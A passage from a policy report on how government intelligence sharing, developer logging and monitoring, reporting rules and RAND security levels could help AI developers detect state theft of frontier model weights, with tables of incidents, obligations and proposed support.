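The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in frontier models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The threats include unauthorized access to models, so weight theft should fall within the agreement. The members don't publish what they exchange, so outsiders can't tell whether one has ever warned another about an intruder.

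More is known about their work against distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Bloomberg reported in April that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum to detect such campaigns, though uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they shared.

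Sharing information suits this problem well because a group that loses its accounts at one developer will probably try another, perhaps with the same payment cards or through the same resellers. The second developer can immediately use a list from the first. Although the companies compete, none gains much when a rival's model is copied. The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption may cover some of these exchanges while the Act remains in force.

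In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that the administration would tell US AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, including who was behind them and how they worked. This commitment is more definite than any the government has made publicly about weight theft. It may also be easier to keep, because developers already have much of the evidence in their account records.

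Indicators of distillation won't reveal someone stealing weights. Distillers can be traced through the accounts they use to send the millions of queries they need, but a weight thief doesn't need to log in as a customer.

Two newer schemes are less developed. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group involving Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange for sharing threat intelligence about AI agents (Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could eventually bring developers warnings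 from France or Canada, but would not include any from American agencies, the largest source.

### Why misuse reports are a different kind of intelligence

Several developers have their own threat-intelligence teams. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released regular reports on people who use their models for hacking, fraud and propaganda.

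In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected a Chinese state group using Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organizations, a few of which succeeded. Anthropic closed the accounts, told the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. This put Anthropic in the FBI's position of notifying victims who may not have known about the intrusion.

A developer can see more of an attacker's activity when it investigates misuse of its product than when it investigates a break-in to its own network. In a misuse case, the attacker is a customer, and every instruction passes through the developer's servers, where staff and software can examine it. An intruder looking for model weights avoids the product and may look like an engineer moving files between clusters. The evidence of a break-in is in login records and network traffic, which a different team usually examines.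 A developer could be excellent at investigating misuse but mediocre at investigating break-ins, and its published reports would show only its misuse work.

OpenAI reported in October 2024 that SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, had used ChatGPT for research and coding while also sending OpenAI employees malicious emails disguised as a user's request for help. OpenAI had acted on what it called credible information from outside, and said the emails did not succeed. Once the company knew which accounts belonged to the group, it could read the group's questions for clues about its targets and tools, which few victims of state groups can do.

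### Who found the known incidents

Public reports describe several security incidents at AI developers. They vary greatly in seriousness, and some were mistakes, not attacks.

| Incident | Who found it | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023: a hacker copied details of its technology from an internal discussion forum | Not public | Staff and the board in April 2023; the public in July 2024, through the New York Times |
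| Google, 2022 to 2023: engineer Linwei Ding copied AI trade secrets | Google | The FBI, which searched Ding's home in January 2024 |
| xAI, 2025: an employee exposed a key that gave access to private models | GitGuardian, a security company | The employee in March; xAI's security team in late April |
| OpenAI, November 2025: a hacker took customer details from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier | Mixpanel | OpenAI, which then told customers |
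| Anthropic, March 2026: the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool | An outside researcher | The public, almost at once |
| Anthropic, April 2026: outsiders reportedly reached an early version of Mythos through a contractor's systems | Not public | The public, through Bloomberg; Anthropic said it was investigating |

None of these is known to have involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model did leak, appearing on a file-sharing network in March 2023, about a week after the company began giving them to approved researchers. That leak needed no detection because the files were public, but a state that copied weights for its own use would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

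The OpenAI case best illustrates what outside intelligence might add. The New York Times reported that executives did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a company has few ways to check such a belief. An intelligence agency, if told of the breach, might have recognized the hacker's server or known who the hacker worked for.

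Ding's case involved an insider with legitimate access, so the usual indicators would have helped little. Prosecutors said he pasted material from Google's files into a notes application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, starting in May 2022. Google looked more closely in December 2023, after he uploaded more files and the company learned that he was presenting himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after they began. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

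Google could reconstruct the theft because it had kept the records. The most important lead, Ding's talk in Beijing, came from outside its network. An agency watching Chinese technology companies might have noticed Ding's start-up months earlier, but it would also have had to connect him to Google and be allowed to tell Google what it had found.

The public record does not credit American intelligence with the first lead in any of the six cases. This is weak evidence that agencies have nothing to offer, since a company that received a secret warning probably could not disclose it. But it does suggest that most first leads now come from developers' own staff, suppliers and outside researchers.

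### Who must report stolen weights

A government can warn other developers about a theft only if it knows about it, and the rules that might require a victim to report a theft have large gaps.

| Rule | When a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Someone gains access to, alters or copies a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
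| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident, including a serious security breach in which someone copies the weights | 5 days for such a breach, under the code |
| US securities rules | A listed company decides that a cyber incident is material to investors | 4 business days after that decision |
| US defense contracts | An incident affects a covered system or the defense information on it | 72 hours from discovery |

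Despite its wording, the California law mostly doesn't cover weight theft. If a foreign service copied a model and used it quietly for research, this part of the law would not require a report because nobody would be injured. New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents from January 1, 2027. Lawmakers rewrote the act in 2026 to follow California's law more closely.

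The EU's rule is the most direct. It applies to providers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The five-day deadline comes from a voluntary code that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed and Meta has not. Companies that have not signed must still report serious incidents without undue delay. An American developer may therefore have a clearer duty to report stolen weights to the EU than to the US government.

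The federal rules apply only in some circumstances. The securities rule doesn't cover private companies, and the attorney general can delay a disclosure that would endanger national security. The defense rule wouldn't cover a theft from a cluster that holds no defense information. CIRCIA, the broader incident-reporting law, could cover some of these cases if CISA's final rule applies to AI developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government how they protected their model weights, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

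The reporting rules do little to get threat information back to AI developers. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to the federal government and will publish anonymous annual summaries from 2027, but those would come far too late to help other developers hunt for the same intruder. The EU's code tells companies what to report but does not oblige the Commission's AI Office to warn their competitors. If a state copied one developer's weights through a flaw at a cloud provider, a second developer using the same provider would have no right under any of these rules to be told. DCISE already passes on such warnings among defense contractors.

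## What AI developers would need to detect a top-tier intrusion

How much help an AI developer needs from the government depends on who is trying to steal its model weights. The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND (2024). They interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and sorted attacks into five categories of operational capacity (OC) by the resources behind a single operation. Each category has a matching security level (SL), the protection a company would need against it.

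| Category | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | A crime syndicate; also an insider with far less money but real access | SL3 |
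| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | A leading state on an ordinary operation | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | One of the most capable states on a top priority | SL5 |

A top-tier operation, shown in the last row, has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. The budget understates the difference because the states that run top-tier operations have spent decades building infrastructure and access, and can intercept communications. An additional operation therefore costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer.

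RAND also expects only a handful of such operations, whereas the top cyber powers can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. A developer is therefore more likely to face an OC4 operation, but a state that came to see a particular model as decisive could use a top-tier operation to steal it.

### What RAND expects of monitoring

The security levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also meets the requirements of the three levels below. At SL2, it logs every sensitive interaction with the weights and tracks copies of them. At SL3, staff review these interactions and software scans for anomalies. The security team also checks frequently whether someone has already broken in, and sets up decoys called honeypots.

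RAND lists SP 800-171 and the then-future CMMC Level 3 among the measures for SL3, the security level meant to defend a company against crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. CMMC Level 3 takes its hunting and intelligence requirements from SP 800-172, which NIST wrote with state intruders in mind. RAND's lower placement seems more realistic for a top-tier operation, since a company could pass a Level 3 assessment with two decent commercial threat-intelligence feeds and a good hunting procedure.

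At SL4, the company protects its monitoring logs in hardware so an intruder who controls the software can't rewrite them. It continuously checks every device with access for signs of compromise, and its own testers regularly try to steal the weights. SL5 mostly adds isolation and physical protection. Except when a model is in production use, its weights stay on a network with no outside connection, behind eight independent layers of security.

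Some of this monitoring has no agreed standard. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, compared 126 of the 2024 measures with standards from NIST and other bodies. The gaps included monitoring of interactions with the weights, high-quality honeypots and continuous checks for compromised devices. An auditor could ask a developer about these but would have no detailed standard to check the answers against.

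RAND's 2024 report focuses on what companies could do themselves, so it discusses government help only briefly. It concludes that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and would probably require assistance from the national security community. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts today's frontier companies at roughly SL3, though this is a commentator's estimate, not an audit result.

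### Building toward the top level

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5, the top security level, by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the first draft requirements for that level and concentrates on those that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized hardware. A developer that prepared early could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA contributed to the draft, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it.

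The draft puts model development on a network with no outside connection. The weights are kept in enclaves within that network. Each enclave is in a single building and has a physical limit on how much data can leave it.

Because the enclaves in this design couldn't reach the internet, warnings about malicious domains would do little to protect them. Warnings about a tampered component, a compromised software supplier or a bribed technician would be more useful. Domain warnings would still help on the developer's office network, where an intruder might begin by stealing an employee's password.

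Shared indicators can do much more to protect model weights than to protect the techniques developers use to build better models. A researcher can give away such a technique in a short conversation, which leaves no log to search. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scheme to these techniques, and its experts worried most about human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planted job candidates.

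### Four conditions for a successful warning

Suppose a state already has an intruder inside a developer's network. Shared intelligence will expose the intruder only if four things happen. An agency must have seen the operation (*K*), and it must share a usable lead in time (*S*). The developer must still hold the relevant logs (*L*), and its search must find the traces (*D*). The chance that all four happen is:

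P = P(K) × P(S | K) × P(L | K, S) × P(D | K, S, L)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the chance of timely sharing if an agency has seen the operation. The numbers below are invented because no public data would support real ones.

| Scenario | Seen | Shared in time | Logs kept | Search works | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 11% |
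| Faster sharing | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Perfect logs and searches, slow sharing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Everything perfect once an agency has seen the operation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Faster sharing, but a better-hidden operation | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5% |

In this example, sharing is the weakest step, and fixing it more than doubles the chance of detection. But better sharing, logs or searches cannot raise that chance above the first factor, the share of such operations that agencies see. If agencies see only half of them, they will never issue a warning about the rest.

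For a top-tier operation, the first factor could be well below one half, because the attacker has years and a billion dollars, some of which it can spend on staying hidden. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This suggests that governments know of more attacks than the public record shows. We can't tell from the interviews what share of all attacks governments know about, because experts can't count attacks that nobody detected.

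The developer's own threat hunters offer a second way to detect an intruder. If they have a 20% chance of success and shared intelligence has a 25% chance, at least one succeeds about 40% of the time, assuming the two are independent. An intruder who can evade an intelligence agency is probably also good at evading the developer, so the real figure would be lower.

The chain also shows that hearing nothing is weak evidence of safety. If a developer believes there is a 20% chance that a top-tier intruder is inside, and the sharing arrangement would expose such an intruder 25% of the time and never gives false alarms, hearing nothing lowers that chance only to about 16%. Managers who took a quiet year as a sign of safety and delayed work on isolating the weights would be worse off than if they had never joined the arrangement.

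### Buying time for a warning

How early a warning must arrive depends heavily on how fast an intruder can transfer the weights out. RAND notes that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Stealing a hypothetical 2-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes, and no agency is likely to clear a warning for release that quickly. Over a connection limited to 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 185 days.

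Limits on outgoing data make theft harder and also make intelligence more useful. An intruder could shorten the transfer by storing the weights less precisely, but even a file a quarter of the original size would take about 46 days to send.

Some of RAND's experts considered these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The SL5 draft requires any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, even though this might rule out training one model across several sites. Mitch and colleagues describe a milder version, in which software slows the output only after it detects an attempt to extract the weights. That would interfere less with ordinary work, but it depends on detecting the attempt.

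### What the government would have to provide

Two sets of proposals cover most of the support a developer would need. Mitch and colleagues recommend ways for agencies and AI companies to cooperate without new regulation. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program led from the White House, including a government-owned data center secure enough for SL5, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

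| Support | Condition it helps most | Closest defense precedent | Proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection aimed at threats to AI developers | Seen | The NSA's tracking of foreign attempts on contractors | Mitch and colleagues; Nevo |
| Fast declassification | Shared in time | The downgraded reports that DCISE sends to members | Mitch and colleagues |
| Cleared staff and secure rooms | Shared in time | The Defense Industrial Base program's classified channel | Mitch and colleagues; Nevo, for clearances |
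| Permission to use indicators on systems holding weights | Search works | Only case-by-case permission | Little discussed |
| Coverage of cloud, chip and data-center suppliers | Seen; logs kept | Partial: eligible suppliers can join the defense program themselves | Mitch and colleagues; Nevo, for mapping the supply chain |
| Counterintelligence warnings about staff | Seen; shared in time | Counterintelligence support for cleared contractors | Nevo, in part |
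| Government hunters, by invitation | Search works | Partial: DC3's forensic help and network sensors | Mitch and colleagues and Nevo, for test attacks instead of hunts |
| Data flowing back to the government | Seen | Voluntary reports and DCISE's monitoring of firewalls | Mitch and colleagues |

Most of these requirements have some precedent in defense. But the existing versions cover defense contractors, and their conditions would sometimes exclude the people or machines that matter most at an AI company.

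### Seeing the operation

Nevo wants the intelligence agencies to dedicate staff to collecting, analyzing and sharing information about state threats to AI systems. These staff would issue regular reports, plus emergency ones about plans to steal, alter or sabotage a model. Mitch and colleagues would first make sure that threats to AI companies have a suitable priority in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which ranks the subjects that US agencies collect intelligence on. The October 2024 promise to do something similar is no longer in force, so a developer can't tell from public documents what priority these threats have now.

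Even successful intelligence collection on AI theft takes analysts away from other work. Developers could make collection more efficient by telling the agencies what to look for. For example, an analyst who reads an intercepted message about a cooling contractor might not connect it to a developer's main cluster unless the developer had named its contractors. Mitch and colleagues therefore suggest starting with talks in which developers describe their needs and agencies explain what they can offer.

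Developers may want strategic assessments more than indicators. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions. An assessment that a particular state had assigned a large team to steal a developer's weights would give threat hunters nothing to search for, but it might persuade the board to pay for isolated enclaves, which would also help against undetected operations.

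#### Suppliers

A thief may not need to enter the developer's network to steal model weights, because the weights often sit on machines that a cloud provider runs, in a building that another company maintains, on chips from a third. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos through a contractor.

Mitch and colleagues suggest a separate sharing body for hardware vendors and service providers. Nevo proposes that the Commerce Department map the AI supply chain down to individual components and shipping routes, to find where someone could tamper with equipment. Both proposals would reach companies that a channel reserved for AI developers would miss.

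If an agency learned that a state had altered a network part in transit, it could also use a map to find out which data centers had received that part and call them. Keeping the map current would take a lot of work, and the map would itself be a valuable target for spies.

#### Warnings about people

A government agency might learn that a foreign intelligence service has paid an engineer or threatened the engineer's family, which is probably a better lead than any detection tool would provide. Cleared defense contractors already report suspicious approaches to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). Nevo proposes that DCSA help CISA design screening for AI staff with sensitive access, and that developers have a clear way to contact the government about threats and suspicious activity.

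Errors in such warnings are also the most dangerous. The engineer may be innocent and unable to see the evidence, and a manager under pressure might treat every colleague from the same country as a suspect. Nevo acknowledges that deeper screening might need exceptions to employment law and cites the rules for nuclear facilities as a precedent.

The SL5 draft presents its five tiers of vetting and monitoring as the strongest private approximation of government clearances, but leaves open whether even these would be enough without government help. It also proposes a more modest measure, which is to require two authorized people for critical operations on the weights. A developer that does this depends less on knowing which employee a foreign service has recruited, and can respond to a vague warning by tightening the rule without accusing anyone.

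### Getting the warning to someone who can use it

The agencies' most likely objection is that sharing could expose their sources. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to give to AI companies, though agencies can still share what they know about running secure facilities. The small number of frontier developers may increase the risk of exposure, because an intruder who sees one of them suddenly search the right server has few explanations besides a tip from an agency.

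One partial answer is a tearline, a version of a classified report written for wider release that omits how the agency got the information. Mitch and colleagues recommend tearlines alongside clearances for vetted staff at AI companies. A tearline can go to everyone who needs it, but it may be too vague to act on. "State actors are interested in AI" gives hunters almost nothing to work with, whereas "Check logins to your storage servers since March" gives them somewhere to start and still protects the source.

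Clearances allow much fuller discussion, but Mitch and colleagues point out that clearances limit who inside the company can hear the result. The company also needs access to a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built and approved for highly classified material. Google already handles classified data, but some newer developers may lack the facilities. Developers preparing for SL5 would build to part of the SCIF construction standard, which might save some work later. But under the draft, the company's own security chief approves the building, so the government would presumably still have to inspect it before sending classified reports there.

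Many AI companies rely on researchers and engineers who are not US citizens, so the defense program's citizenship rule would often hinder them. A company could give the leads to a small team of cleared citizens, but they might not know the training cluster well enough to interpret what they find. If the engineer who wrote the cluster's storage software is Canadian, for example, the team could ask for particular logs without explaining why. This would often work, but the engineer might have spotted the problem sooner with the full story. The government could also approve a few named non-citizens in advance, so nobody has to apply during an emergency.

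#### A new center or the old channels

People disagree about where developers should get this information. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends an AI sharing center, set up through the Department of Homeland Security, where developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. Hersman argues for a dedicated AI threat fusion center. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that strengthening existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

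Meserole's members already have good access to officials, so existing channels are more attractive to them than to a smaller developer. But the argument about speed is strong. Mitch and colleagues found that the number of agencies a company might contact already causes confusion, and they warn that companies have made little use of many earlier government platforms. As a compromise, they propose one lead agency for AI developers, perhaps with an AI group inside the existing IT-ISAC if developers want one. They think CISA or the NSA might suit intelligence work better than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although each has drawbacks.

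For a lead about a top-tier intrusion, the choice of institution probably matters less than having a named person with a security clearance at each developer who answers the phone at night. Any of these institutions could keep a list of these contacts.

Critics might also object that secret warnings would favor a few large companies over start-ups that don't receive them. It would be fairer to help any developer whose models exceed a certain level of risk, but that level is hard to define. In one design that Mitch and colleagues describe, the threshold depends on the computing power used in training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match today's threshold model in two years with an eighth of the computing power, and a fixed threshold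 would miss the new model. Agencies could adjust the threshold regularly or base it on what a model can do.

### Searching where the weights are

The developer must be allowed to use a warning on the systems that hold weights, but the defense program's rules may prevent this. This problem has received much less attention than clearances, although it would be easy to fix. A standing authorization could name those systems, including any at a cloud provider, and the security companies that monitor them. The agencies would take on a little more risk because more people would handle the indicators.

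The developer also needs to have kept its logs, perhaps for years for a top-tier operation, and the government can help with this only indirectly. An intruder with years to spend will probably try to erase the evidence, and SL4's hardware-protected logs help guard against that.

#### Inviting the government in

A developer with good logs may still lack people who know how a particular state carries out intrusions. Government hunters could bring that knowledge and use classified leads without disclosing them to the developer. Nevo proposes a similar arrangement for testing, in which teams from the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Mitch and colleagues also suggest help from the NSA and CISA, including "purple team" exercises, in which attackers and defenders work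 together.

A test attack would show whether the developer's monitoring can catch a skilled intruder, while a threat hunt would look for one who is already inside. The same teams could perhaps do both, since a team that has planned how to steal the weights knows where a real thief might have left traces.

Many developers would hesitate to let intelligence officers into their networks, because the machines hold trade secrets and customers' conversations and because the NSA also assesses models before release. A written invitation could limit the government's team to certain systems and dates, keep the data on the developer's premises, and bar the team from passing anything to officials who evaluate models. The developer would still have to trust the government to keep to these terms. It could reduce the risk by having its own staff run the searches while the government's team suggests what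 to search for, though that would be slower and might reveal more to the staff about the source of the government's intelligence.

#### Sending information back

One developer's findings can help agencies detect the same operation elsewhere. If the developer's threat hunters find an altered program on a storage server, the NSA might recognize code it has seen on a foreign network and learn which other developers the attackers are targeting. CSET notes that AI companies hold valuable threat intelligence of their own and cites Microsoft's work with OpenAI as an example.

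Developers' lawyers have reasons to be cautious about sharing information. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share with each other under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government. Mitch and colleagues recommended amending the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to make clear that it covers AI developers and flaws specific to AI. The amendment would cost little, but it depends on a law that Congress has struggled even to renew.

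Mitch and colleagues warn that more information than a security team can process may crowd out the items that would stop an attack, and Meserole also wants channels to favor useful signals over volume. A developer could start by sending agencies only unexplained events on systems that hold model weights, and send more if the agencies can show that they use what they receive.

### Voluntary, contractual and statutory designs

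The government could offer this support to willing companies, attach it to federal contracts or make some of it law. Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches for AI by studying seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The ratings in the table are their judgments of each approach as a whole, not only its intelligence sharing.

| Approach | Who would take part | Consequence of falling short | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
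|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Willing developers | None | Low | Low |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Loss of certificate and public disclosure | Medium-low | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Loss of federal business | Medium | Medium |
| Standards set by law | All high-risk developers | Penalties, up to suspension of operations | High | High |

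Voluntary cooperation is the quickest approach to start, and it suits intelligence sharing because neither side can easily force the other to be frank. An agency could give ten people security clearances and begin calling them without waiting for Congress. But a developer under pressure to release its next model may put off expensive work on its logs, and Nevo argues that competition discourages a company from investing heavily in security unless its rivals do the same. Officials can also stop calling when their priorities change.

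A contractual design would give the government more leverage and could use existing purchasing rules. It would also repeat a weakness of the Defense Industrial Base program, because a developer's protection would depend on its business with the government. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense shows how quickly that relationship can change, and a foreign state would want the weights just as much after a contract ended. If the conditions were too strict, some developers might also turn down federal work.

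A statute could cover every high-risk developer, whether or not it had a contract. Mitch and colleagues outline a version with inspections, incident reports and independent penetration tests by the government. Congress could also set a minimum period for keeping logs and rules for using government indicators on systems that hold weights. The costs would be considerable, especially for smaller companies, and officials may lack the expertise to keep the rules current. Mitch and colleagues also fear a "checklist mentality", in which companies do the minimum an inspector will accept.

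A combination of these designs looks more promising than any one of them. Warnings and hunts could stay voluntary, since they depend on trust, while a law could require developers to keep their logs and promptly report any theft of weights. A reporting duty wouldn't guarantee that intelligence agencies detect a hidden operation, but it would improve their chances, because an intrusion found at one developer can show them what to look for at the others.
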